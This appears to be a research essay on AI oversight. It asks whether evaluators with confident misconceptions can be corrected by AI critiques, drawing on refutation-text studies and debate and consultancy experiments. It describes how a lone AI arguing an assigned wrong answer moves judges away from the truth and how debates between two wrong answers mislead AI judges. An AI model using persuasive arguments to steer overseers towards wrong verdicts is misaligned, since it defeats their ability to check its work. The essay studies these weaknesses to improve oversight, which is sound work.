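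*Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment in which confident errors that people corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. The two findings are compatible because the danger is limited to confident people who later forget the correction.

In an oversight scheme, how evaluators fail matters as much as how often they fail. An evaluator who was unsure about filters and forgets the critique is unsure again and may ask a colleague, but one who was confident and forgets it is likely to return to the old rule and approve the next biased filter without hesitation.

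### Refutation texts after two weeks and after a month

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the effects of refutation texts last. *The effectiveness of refutation texts to correct misconceptions among educators* (2020) found that the texts reduced practising teachers' belief in common misconceptions about education, but the effect disappeared within a month. The texts did not change the teachers' intention to use methods based on those misconceptions.

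Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, repeated the experiment with 64 trainee teachers in the Basque Country, whose opinions they thought might be less fixed. Each trainee read refutations of six misconceptions and nothing about three others. Belief in the refuted ideas fell straight after reading. Thirty days later it was back to about its original level, though still lower than belief in the three unrefuted ideas. Refuting an idea had no detectable effect on the trainees' intentions to use the corresponding methods.

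Mason and Geller found a more lasting effect. Their students judged the six science misconceptions before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Each student read refutation texts on three topics and ordinary texts on the other three. The table shows how often the students endorsed the misconceptions.

| What students read | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
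| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Ordinary text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The refutation texts were 19 points ahead of ordinary texts immediately after reading and 16 points ahead two weeks later. Students lost about a fifth of their initial gain with both kinds of text, so naming the misconception seems to have made the initial gain larger without slowing its loss. The gain after ordinary texts was too small to distinguish from chance. Students who had found a text more surprising were still more likely to have given up the misconception two weeks later, with nearly double the odds for each extra point of surprise.

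Other experiments are split in the same way. Mason and Geller cite four earlier studies in which the benefit of refutation lasted and three in which beliefs returned to where they had started.

### Why some corrections fade

The longer delay, 30 days rather than two weeks, may explain the difference. But Ferrero and colleagues describe an experiment on projectile motion in which the effect on trainee teachers was still significant after two months. That experiment combined refutation texts with physical demonstrations, which may have made the lesson more memorable. The meta-analysis by Danielson and colleagues also found that the average advantage of refutation texts did not depend on the delay, but that advantage could persist even if the refutation and comparison groups both drifted back towards the misconception.

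Ferrero and colleagues think the subject may explain the difference, because the lasting effect was in physics and the short-lived ones were in education. A related possibility is that people go on hearing the misconception. When trainees were asked what they had learned about each idea during the study, about a quarter of their answers were that they had received information contradicting the refutation text. Their average belief in those misconceptions was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 where the information had agreed with the text. But these are self-reports, and trainees who still believed a myth may have been more inclined to notice support for it. Mason and Geller, by contrast, suspect that their students didn't think about the topics at all between the tests.

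The way researchers measure belief may matter too. Mason and Geller asked for a true or false answer, while Ferrero and colleagues used a five-point scale, which can detect small shifts in belief that a true/false question would miss. None of these studies varied the delay, the subject and the measure separately, so the reason their results differ remains uncertain.

### One verdict or hundreds

An evaluator who judges a piece of work minutes after reading a critique needs to hold the corrected belief only long enough to reach a verdict. Tests that researchers give straight after a text are a fair guide to this case, and perhaps a pessimistic one. Mason and Geller's students had to answer without the texts, but an evaluator can reread the critique, go back to the code and take their time. If the evaluator of the patient records rejects the analysis and forgets why a week later, the verdict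 still stands, and a developer can still train a model on it.

An evaluator who judges hundreds of analyses depends more on memory, though less so if a critic comments on every one. Each critique can remind them of the correct idea, and Mason and Geller conjecture that repeated exposure would slow the return of misconceptions. The task is harder when the critic misses a flaw or there is no critic, because the evaluator has to think of colliders unprompted, while the old rule comes to mind easily.

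Suppose that, three weeks after the critique, the evaluator reviews a study of X and Y that includes only patients admitted to hospital. Either condition can lead to admission, so the study has the same flaw as the first analysis, but the evaluator has to recognise it without a line of code that drops people. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* is somewhat encouraging. It found that a misconception interfered less with people's reading of a new text if they had recently read a refutation of that misconception. But they read the new text soon after the refutation, and the study measured how they read, not whether they could find a mistake.

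The experiments on fading also lead to very different forecasts. If 100 evaluators each judged one biased filter and behaved like Mason and Geller's students, 61 would approve it before reading a refutation, 21 straight afterwards and 29 two weeks later, so most of the benefit would remain. If they behaved like the trainee teachers, the number approving it would be back near 61 within a month.

The evaluator of the patient records is in much the same position as the trainees, because the old rule looks right again whenever removing unsuitable records really does improve an analysis. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that intuitive theories persist for a similar reason, since the sun still looks as if it moves and people still talk about sunrise and warm coats.

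Butler told Duke Today (2012) that students who practise retrieving the correct information may avoid going back to their old errors. An oversight scheme could give evaluators this practice by occasionally showing them an analysis whose filter is known to be biased, without a critique, and then explaining the flaw to anyone who missed it. These cases would also show who had returned to the old rule.

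## Whether AI arguments move evaluators towards the truth

Almost every correction in the studies described so far was true. AI critics are sometimes wrong, and an evaluator who can be talked out of a wrong belief may also be talked out of a right one. Suppose an epidemiologist sees that the filter in the patient records creates a false link, but an AI argues fluently that dropping uninformative records is standard practice. If this argument sways the epidemiologist as easily as a correct critique sways an evaluator with the misconception, persuasive explanations will change verdicts without making them more accurate.

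An oversight scheme therefore has to track how often evaluators move from a wrong answer to the right one (beneficial change) and how often they move from the right answer to a wrong one (harmful change). Studies of refutation texts reveal little about harmful change, because the texts were accurate. Measuring both rates requires experiments in which some of the corrections are false.

### False corrections after a confident error

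Janet Metcalfe, who helped discover the hypercorrection effect, and Teal Eich report five such experiments in *Memory and truth*. Other psychologists had argued that correcting a false belief and planting one work the same way in memory. If so, people who were confidently right should adopt false feedback as readily as people who were confidently wrong adopt true feedback.

Students at Columbia University took the same kind of quiz as in the earlier hypercorrection experiments, but were told to learn the word that appeared in red after each answer. In three of the experiments, this word was randomly either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The students later had to recall the red word, and then give the answer they thought was true. The table shows the correlation, from −1 to 1, between their confidence in their first answer and their recall of the red word.

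| Experiment | Wrong answer, then true feedback | Wrong answer, then false feedback | Right answer, then false feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Fifth (students learned which feedback was false) | 0.39 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Students who had answered wrongly accepted both true and false feedback, and the more confident they had been, the more readily they accepted it. Among students who had answered correctly, greater confidence did not make them more likely to accept false feedback. This difference favours people who were right to begin with.

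Metcalfe and Eich explain this with a question about the largest American state east of the Mississippi. Someone who correctly answers Georgia probably knows roughly where the river runs, and can reject Texas at once. Someone who answers Minnesota is wrong about where the river runs, so they have no basis for rejecting Texas.

Seeing a false word could make students less likely to repeat a right answer. In the fourth experiment, students who had been right gave the true answer on the final test 87% of the time after seeing a false word, compared with 95% after seeing the right word. In the third experiment, the figures were 69% and 99%. The loss disappeared in the fifth, where the students knew which words were false.

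The experiments measure memory better than belief. The students were told to learn the red word, and they could remember it without accepting it. Still, the Mississippi example illustrates a real danger for the evaluator of the patient records, who doesn't know that whether to control for a variable depends on its causal role. A bad critic could persuade them that filters always cause bias. They would then reject the biased filter, but also a sound comparison of patients of the same age.

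### One AI arguing for an assigned answer

An AI critic can give an evaluator reasons. Safety researchers study the effect of such arguments with a protocol called consultancy, in which one AI argues to the evaluator for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used consultancy on claims about COVID-19, because many people have firm views about the disease.

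Researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges marked claims as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for one answer over three rounds, citing sources and replying to the judge's questions, after which the judge answered again. The AI argued for the right answer half the time. Over 448 sessions, the judges' accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

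Judges changed their answers more often than that small change suggests. The AI opposed the judge's first answer in 223 sessions. In 83 of them the judge was wrong and the AI was right, and 74.7% of these judges switched to the AI's answer. In the other 140 the judge was right and the AI was wrong, and 50.7% of these judges switched. Of the 133 judgments that changed, only 62 (47%) moved towards the truth.

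The AI defended each answer equally often, while the judges started out right more often than not, so the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. A real critic would presumably be right more often, so the 47% doesn't carry over directly to oversight.

### How far a change of mind tracks the truth

The two rates can be separated from the AI's record. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Judges move towards the truth at a rate of 0.747 × *p*, and away from it at a rate of 0.507 × (1 − *p*). The share of changes that go towards the truth is therefore

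0.747*p* / (0.747*p* + 0.507(1 − *p*)).

| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Changes of mind that go towards the truth |
|---|---|
| 37% (as in the experiment) | 47% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 82% |
| 90% | 93% |

A judge who accepted every objection would move towards the truth exactly as often as the AI was right. The judges' own discernment therefore accounts for the gap between the two columns, which is ten points when the AI is right half the time and three when it is right 90% of the time. A judge's change of mind multiplies the odds that the AI was right by about 1.5. A developer who learns that a critic persuaded an evaluator has therefore learned little about whether the critic was correct.

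Treating the sessions as independent puts the 60% figure between roughly 55% and 64%, but the true range is probably wider because the same people judged several claims. The calculation also assumes that judges' opinion of the AI doesn't affect how often they give way. If they knew it was usually right, they would probably defer more often to both good and bad arguments, and their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

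Mainstream judges were persuaded by a wrong AI in 60.5% of cases and by a correct one in 77.5%. For sceptical judges the figures were 39.1% and 72.1%, so sceptics were better at telling good arguments from bad. People who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 may simply be harder to persuade with confident claims and citations, though Rahman and colleagues did not test that.

The AI consultant's style of argument gave judges little indication of whether it was right. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models found in about half the sessions, whether the consultant was right (52% and 56% in the two groups of judges) or wrong (43% and 48%). Appeals to emotion were rare, so an evaluator who listened for bluster or flattery would miss most of the bad arguments.

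### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the evaluator decides. Their premise was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Some early evidence supported the proposal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. The AIs could read a text that the judges could not, so the judges mostly needed information.

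Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on judges who already held views on the COVID-19 claims. In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points. Mainstream judges finished 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because the lone consultant lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, and their 4.7-point advantage from debate over consultancy was not statistically significant.

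The next table separates judges by how sure they were beforehand, so it is the closest this research comes to studying evaluators with a misconception. It shows the share of initially wrong judges who ended up right and the share of initially right judges who ended up wrong.

| Confidence beforehand | Protocol | Beneficial change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Debate | 61.5% | 11.8% |
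| | Consultancy | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| 40 to 70 | Debate | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| | Consultancy | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| 70 to 100 | Debate | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| | Consultancy | 41.9% | 26.7% |

Debate mainly protected judges who were already right. Harmful change was significantly rarer under debate than under consultancy at every level of confidence, but the differences in beneficial change were not statistically significant. Among the most confident judges, consultancy corrected a larger share of errors than debate did, though that may be chance.

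Suppose 100 confident judges include 60 who are right and 40 who are wrong. At these rates, a debate would correct about 13 and mislead 8, leaving 65 right. Consultancy would correct about 17 and mislead 16, leaving 61 right. Debate is the better protocol, but two-thirds of the confidently wrong judges would still be wrong after it. Confident judges corrected their errors about half as often as the least confident judges, the same pattern found in most of the experiments on students' misconceptions.

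Judges also had a better sense of how much to trust their own answers after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from only one AI. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better to answer "50%" every time. They were still overconfident after debate, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%.

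These figures come from the first version of the paper, in which human judges saw only COVID-19 claims. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change claims and reports that debate's advantage ranges from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 advantage is still 10 points, so the 4-point advantage is probably for climate claims.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar technology

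Carro and colleagues ran further human experiments in 2026, with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers. On that topic, people first said whether working quantum computers exist, then chose between two detailed statements, for example that the consulting firm McKinsey expects thousands of them by 2030, or that it expects the first one by then. They chose again after a debate or a consultancy session in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. Each person judged only one topic, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds.

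| Protocol | General belief beforehand | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate produced a statistically significant overall gain, while consultancy produced none. Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 moved to the truth. After consultancy, 34 people changed their answer and 16 of them (47%) moved to the truth, the same share as when the lone AI opposed the judges of COVID-19 claims. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

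People who started with a false general belief gained most, at 24 points. The reversals that Carro and colleagues report suggest why. Debate corrected 13 of this group's 36 wrong answers (36%), compared with 6 of 18 (33%) among people whose general belief was true. The false belief led to many more errors, but those errors were no harder to correct. This is encouraging for an evaluator whose mistakes all come from one bad rule, although the groups are tiny and the 24-point gain was not statistically significant on its own. People with a false general belief also still did worse than chance after a debate.

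These people may not be much like the evaluator of the patient records. Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, so that beliefs would be weak, and average confidence beforehand was only 58. Many of the false beliefs were probably closer to a lack of knowledge than to a misconception. People who were less confident at the start gained about four points more from debate than those who were more confident. That difference was not significant, but it was in the same direction as the COVID-19 results.

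An evaluator needs a correction to carry over to the next piece of work, and Carro and colleagues also tested whether it does. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, for instance, they might ask whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who has learned that supersonic airliners existed should choose the commercial flight. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the related one, and the difference was not significant.

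Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because people were about as accurate on the related claim as others were on the claim they had seen debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment is compatible with full transfer and with hardly any.

Pooling judgments helped more. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a claim after the debate did not improve accuracy. But groups in which most members held the false general belief reached only 44.4% accuracy with voting, up from 19.4%, so evaluators who share a mistake can still outvote one who doesn't.

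### AI judges given false beliefs

Developers also use AI models as judges, and these might seem easier to correct than people with reputations to protect. To test this, Carro and colleagues wrote true or false general beliefs into the instructions given to several models and had them judge the same debates. The table shows how often judges with false beliefs were right.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
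|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate made two of these judges worse. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved more than any other commercial model, was wrong four times out of five. For Claude Sonnet 4, a single consultant corrected false beliefs better than debate did, raising accuracy from 11% to 21%, but it also lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 92% to 75%.

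Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and helps less when the judge has to revise a belief. The model judges probably already had the relevant facts from training, so the debate gave them little new information. The instructions also told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Some of the judges' resistance to the arguments may therefore come from following the first instruction, and that part is not evidence of how a human evaluator would respond.

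### Evaluators who already trust the AI

Judges in these experiments had no reason to expect a lone consultant to be right. Real evaluators usually know that the system they are checking is right most of the time, and that belief can shape how they read the evidence. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then had about 20 minutes to research it online.

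GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers ended up right on 73% to 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer made them more confident in the wrong option, and their research made them even more confident. But they showed some discernment, because they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones.

Many of them treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. One wrote that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. This test works poorly for evaluators who lack the relevant idea. The evaluator of the patient records could spend an hour looking for problems with dropping uninformative records, find plenty of sensible advice about cleaning data, and end up more confident than before.

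Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better overall than the other half. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth, which is unsurprising if GPT-4 could not detect its own errors.

Deference may also explain some apparent successes. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suggest that people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This works when the person and the model can each answer questions the other can't, but it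 doesn't protect against errors they share.

How impressive debate's results are depends partly on what it was compared with. In both sets of human experiments, the comparison was a lone consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always trusted it would be wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a leading model that simply gave the answer it thought was right.

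### Factual claims and technical flaws

The judges in these human experiments were members of the public deciding which of two statements was true. They did not have to find flaws in an analysis, and they could reach a correct verdict without understanding why the statement was true. For example, someone can accept that supersonic airliners existed because one debater named the Concorde and the other had no good reply. Carro and colleagues also did not have subject experts verify their statements, which a test built on technical flaws would almost certainly need.

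Professional evaluators know more than the public about the subject, which should help them reject bad arguments, just as students who knew where the Mississippi runs could reject Texas. But an evaluator with a misconception may recognise it in the arguments of the debater who is wrong. In a debate about the patient records, the AI defending the filter would be stating the evaluator's own rule in better words.

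Researchers have begun to run these tests on technical work, with AI models as judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one model answers a coding or logic problem, and a critic model independently decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. This is closer to real critique than a debate with assigned sides, because a critic that finds nothing wrong doesn't have to invent an objection. Carro and colleagues cite related work on code and logic in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

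Debate can also mislead a judge when neither side is right. Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a solution to a programming problem and argue for it to an AI judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Each debater answered the other's objections confidently, and the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right.

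Human judges of COVID-19 claims and new technologies never had to choose between two wrong answers, because one of the two was always true. In technical work, that choice could be common. Suppose that filtering a set of patient records creates a false link between X and Y. One AI might report from those records that X protects against Y, and its opponent might argue that Y protects against X. An evaluator who believes that filtering can only remove bias would have no reason to suspect that both are wrong, and the debate would never mention the filter.

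## How often confirming a flaw means giving up a belief

A misconception hinders oversight only when an evaluator would have to give it up to confirm a flaw, and no published study appears to have measured how often that happens. The closest work, by Recchia and colleagues, measured how far trust in an AI's answer shapes an evaluator's judgment, but not whether the AI's mistakes matched something the evaluator already believed about law or surgery. For now, any estimate has to rely on evidence collected for other purposes.

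### Slips, gaps and beliefs

Confirming a flaw can ask one of three things of an evaluator.

| What confirming the flaw takes | Example | What the critique has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a slip | The AI reports 20 patients with X, but the file has 200. | A pointer to the number |
| Learning something new | The AI drops the patients with neither condition. The evaluator has never considered whether that can create a link. | A pointer and an explanation |
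| Abandoning a belief | The AI drops the same patients. The evaluator is sure that this can only reduce bias. | A pointer, an explanation and a reason to give up the old rule |

The last two rows describe the same flaw as seen by two people. A team of epidemiologists and a team of programmers could therefore review the same hundred analyses and find very different numbers of flaws that contradict their beliefs.

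Very advanced work contains slips too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of the agents used formulas that an earlier paper had derived for five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have found some of these errors obvious. Someone who doesn't know why the number of dimensions matters would need an explanation, but would be unlikely to firmly believe that it doesn't matter.

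### Flaws that a test can settle

Sometimes an evaluator can confirm a flaw before changing the belief that hid it. A programmer who is certain that a sorting function works can still reject it as soon as a test prints the numbers out of order, and find out later why it failed.

Testing the filter on data for which everyone already knows the answer works better than rerunning the analysis on all 400 patients, which doesn't settle whether the filter created the link. Suppose the evaluator flips two coins 400 times and deletes every pair in which both land tails. In the roughly 300 pairs that remain, the second coin always lands heads when the first lands tails, but only about half the time when the first lands heads. Coins don't influence each other, so the deletion must have created this link. The evaluator can now reject the AI's analysis while still thinking that filters usually reduce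 bias.

Some evaluators would still dismiss the coin flips as irrelevant, and many flaws, such as an analysis that asked the wrong question, can't be tested this way. But where such tests exist, evaluators can confirm more flaws without first changing their minds.

### A simple model

Suppose a critic correctly reports every flaw. Let *q* be the share of flaws that contradict a confident belief. Evaluators confirm a share *b* of those and a share *a* of the rest. Overall, they confirm

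(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*,

which is the same as *a* − *q*(*a* − *b*). The frequency of misconceptions therefore matters only to the extent that *a* and *b* differ.

Correction rates from earlier experiments can stand in for *a* and *b*. The table shows the share of flaws evaluators would confirm if one flaw in five contradicted one of their beliefs, and if four in five did.

| Source of the rates | *a* | *b* | Confirmed if *q* = 0.2 | Confirmed if *q* = 0.8 |
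|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versteeg and colleagues, medical students | 0.61 | 0.36 | 56% | 41% |
| Rich and colleagues, first experiment, verdict only | 0.54 | 0.31 | 49% | 36% |
| Rich and colleagues, first experiment, with explanations | 0.75 | 0.71 | 74% | 72% |
| Rich and colleagues, second experiment, with explanations | 0.58 | 0.65 | 59% | 64% |

At the medical students' rates, evaluators would do 15 percentage points worse if flaws often contradicted their beliefs than if they rarely did. With the explained corrections in the third row, the difference is two points, and in the last row evaluators would do slightly better if more flaws contradicted their beliefs. If a good explanation closes the gap between confident and hesitant errors, the frequency of misconceptions hardly matters.

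All these rates come from students answering test questions, and professionals reviewing someone's work could do better or worse.

The rates also leave out slips, which evaluators should confirm almost every time. If half the flaws that contradict no belief are slips and evaluators confirm all of them, *a* rises from 0.61 to about 0.81 while *b* stays at 0.36. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 then lowers the share of flaws confirmed from 72% to 45%.

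Having several evaluators vote can widen the gap. If three people judge independently at the medical students' rates, a majority confirms 66% of the other flaws but only 30% of those that contradict a belief. Going from *q* = 0.2 to *q* = 0.8 would then cut the share of flaws confirmed from 59% to 37%. Voting makes the more likely judgment even more likely, whether or not it is correct. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, because colleagues who share a misconception may not judge independently.

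### Experts who reversed a marking

Experts do change their minds about particular answers when an AI disagrees with them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several of the 50 physics problems that it had answered correctly. When they checked with the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions.

The paper doesn't report how many cases there were. The opposite, a physicist wrongly standing by their own solution against Astra's, could have happened on at most one problem, because Astra ended with 49 correct answers. No agent solved that problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve.

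Audits of other test questions also led to many changes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had marked wrong. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, used AI answers to choose questions for experts to recheck. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced the corrected set.

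| Audit | What people reviewed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues, three benchmarks drawn from public sources | 152 cases marked as AI errors | Attributed 148 to a faulty question, answer key or grader |
| *IslamicTurathBench* | 462 questions | Corrected 112 |
| Epoch AI | 350 problems | Corrected 135 and removed 12 |

Few of these changes clearly required anyone to give up a belief. The physicists recruited by Ansari and colleagues were checking other people's answer keys, and on two of the three benchmarks they were mostly overruling grading software. The grader once gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal. The experts on the Islamic tradition revised 78 reference answers, but some revisions only clarified or completed an answer, and they changed which multiple-choice option counted as correct in 12 questions. Epoch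 AI doesn't classify its errors, so the 42% of problems it changed could contain many misconceptions or none.

People notice some errors without any argument. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors wrote difficult questions for AI models. Several found a mistake by writing out their solution, and many revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. A mathematician who corrects a line of algebra gives up one result but can keep every idea behind it, whereas the evaluator of the patient records would have to give up the rule that made the result look right.

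### Reviewers who changed a score

Peer review offers larger numbers. At ICLR, a major machine learning conference, reviewers score each paper and can change their scores after the authors' rebuttal. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) records the scores before and after the rebuttal.

| Year | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell | Score unchanged |
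|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,878 | 4,666 (17%) | 359 (1%) | 21,853 (81%) |
| 2025 | 46,353 | 10,728 (23%) | 640 (1%) | 34,985 (75%) |

More than nine in ten score changes were increases, mostly because authors argue only for higher scores. Nobody has established which of the reviewers' original criticisms were correct, so a higher score could mean that a reviewer dropped either a mistaken objection or a sound one.

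A changed score also doesn't show that an argument persuaded the reviewer. The strongest predictors of change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Disagreement among reviewers fell by 9 to 10%, and many reviewers raised their scores within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had had little time to reply. Rebuttals that supported a clarification with evidence were more likely than vague ones to lead to a higher score. But such evidence often fills a gap in what the reviewer knows about the paper without changing their general beliefs.

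Unchanged scores are just as ambiguous. In 2025, only 39% of the reviewers who kept their score took part in the discussion, compared with 87% of those who raised it. Many who kept their score without taking part may never have considered the authors' arguments, let alone resisted them.

Two other analyses add little about direction. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), the overall score changed in 29.7% of reviews after a rebuttal, mostly by half a point. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment at ICLR in which reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews didn't change their scores more than reviewers who received none.

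### Why developers reject AI comments on code

Software developers often explain in writing why they reject a criticism. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, analysed 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews proposed code changes, and the developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The table gives the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

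| Reason for rejecting the comment | Number | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| There was no such problem | 7,570 | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 4,141 | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 3,204 | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 1,763 | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 822 | 4.7% |

The comments in the second and third rows, which Lin and colleagues regard as technically valid, make up 42% of all rejections. The developers who rejected them mostly didn't dispute the facts. One declined to add error handling because the code was an early prototype. Such a developer needs no conceptual change, since they may already agree with everything the critic wrote.

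Any misconceptions are probably in the first row. A language model assigned most of the labels from the comment and the reply, so a developer who wrongly insisted that a real bug was harmless would be counted there along with the developers who were right. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page might go on requesting more results forever, and the developer answered that the server decides when to stop. That sounds right, but a mistaken developer would sound equally sure. If developers were wrong in a tenth of the cases in that row, they dismissed 757 correct comments as false alarms, compared with the 11,297 comments they accepted. If they were wrong in half, they dismissed 3,785. These developers were also unusual in replying, since only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in the selected projects drew a reply.

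*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines 470 replies to unresolved AI comments on developers' code. Core developers, who do most of a project's work, said that the design was intentional in 29% of their replies, compared with 17% for occasional contributors. They called the suggestion incorrect less often, in 11% of replies compared with 19%. We would expect the first difference if people with more knowledge are more committed to their views, but it could also arise because core developers know more about why the code looks as it does.

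People may also ignore a correct comment without disputing it. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments by human reviewers, while the rate for valid comments from AI tools ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%. The tools are now old, and comments attached to a specific place in the code led to changes more often than general ones. Counting every ignored comment as a misconception would greatly exaggerate how common misconceptions are.

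### A correct objection that took fifteen years

Mathematics offers a clear case of an expert resisting a correct objection. In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) describes a paper he published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989. They claimed to prove an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's that connected two classes of mathematical objects. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson released a paper whose argument implied that their main result could not be true.

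Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

He gives two reasons. Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but couldn't show where the proof went wrong, so nobody could tell whether the mistake was in the proof or the counterexample. Mathematicians also rely on reputations, and he and his coauthor both had strong ones. Other researchers stopped using the result, but no one challenged the two of them on it.

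The counterexample failed to settle the question because it was hard to check. The coin flips work better because nobody doubts that two coins are independent. The case also suggests that a critic should locate the flaw as well as show that one exists. Voevodsky's remedy was to write mathematics in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, so he would no longer have to worry about convincing others that his arguments were correct.

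Great ability and fifteen years to think are not always enough for someone to give up a mistaken belief, though a single famous case can't show how often experts behave like this.

### Reasons to expect a low share

Most flaws may be slips or gaps, which would make the evaluator of the patient records unusual. The audits mostly support this, because the errors with a known cause tend to be missing assumptions, faulty graders and mistakes in a particular solution.

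Specialisation is another reason to think that confirming a flaw may not mean giving up a belief. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and say that a specialist in one of three sample problems would probably not know the terminology of the other two. People seldom have firm beliefs about questions whose terms they don't understand. As AI systems take on work further from what their evaluators know, more of the flaws that evaluators miss could come from gaps in their knowledge rather than mistaken beliefs. Critiques would then less often have to overturn a belief to teach evaluators something, though evaluators would also find it harder to tell a good critique from a bad one.

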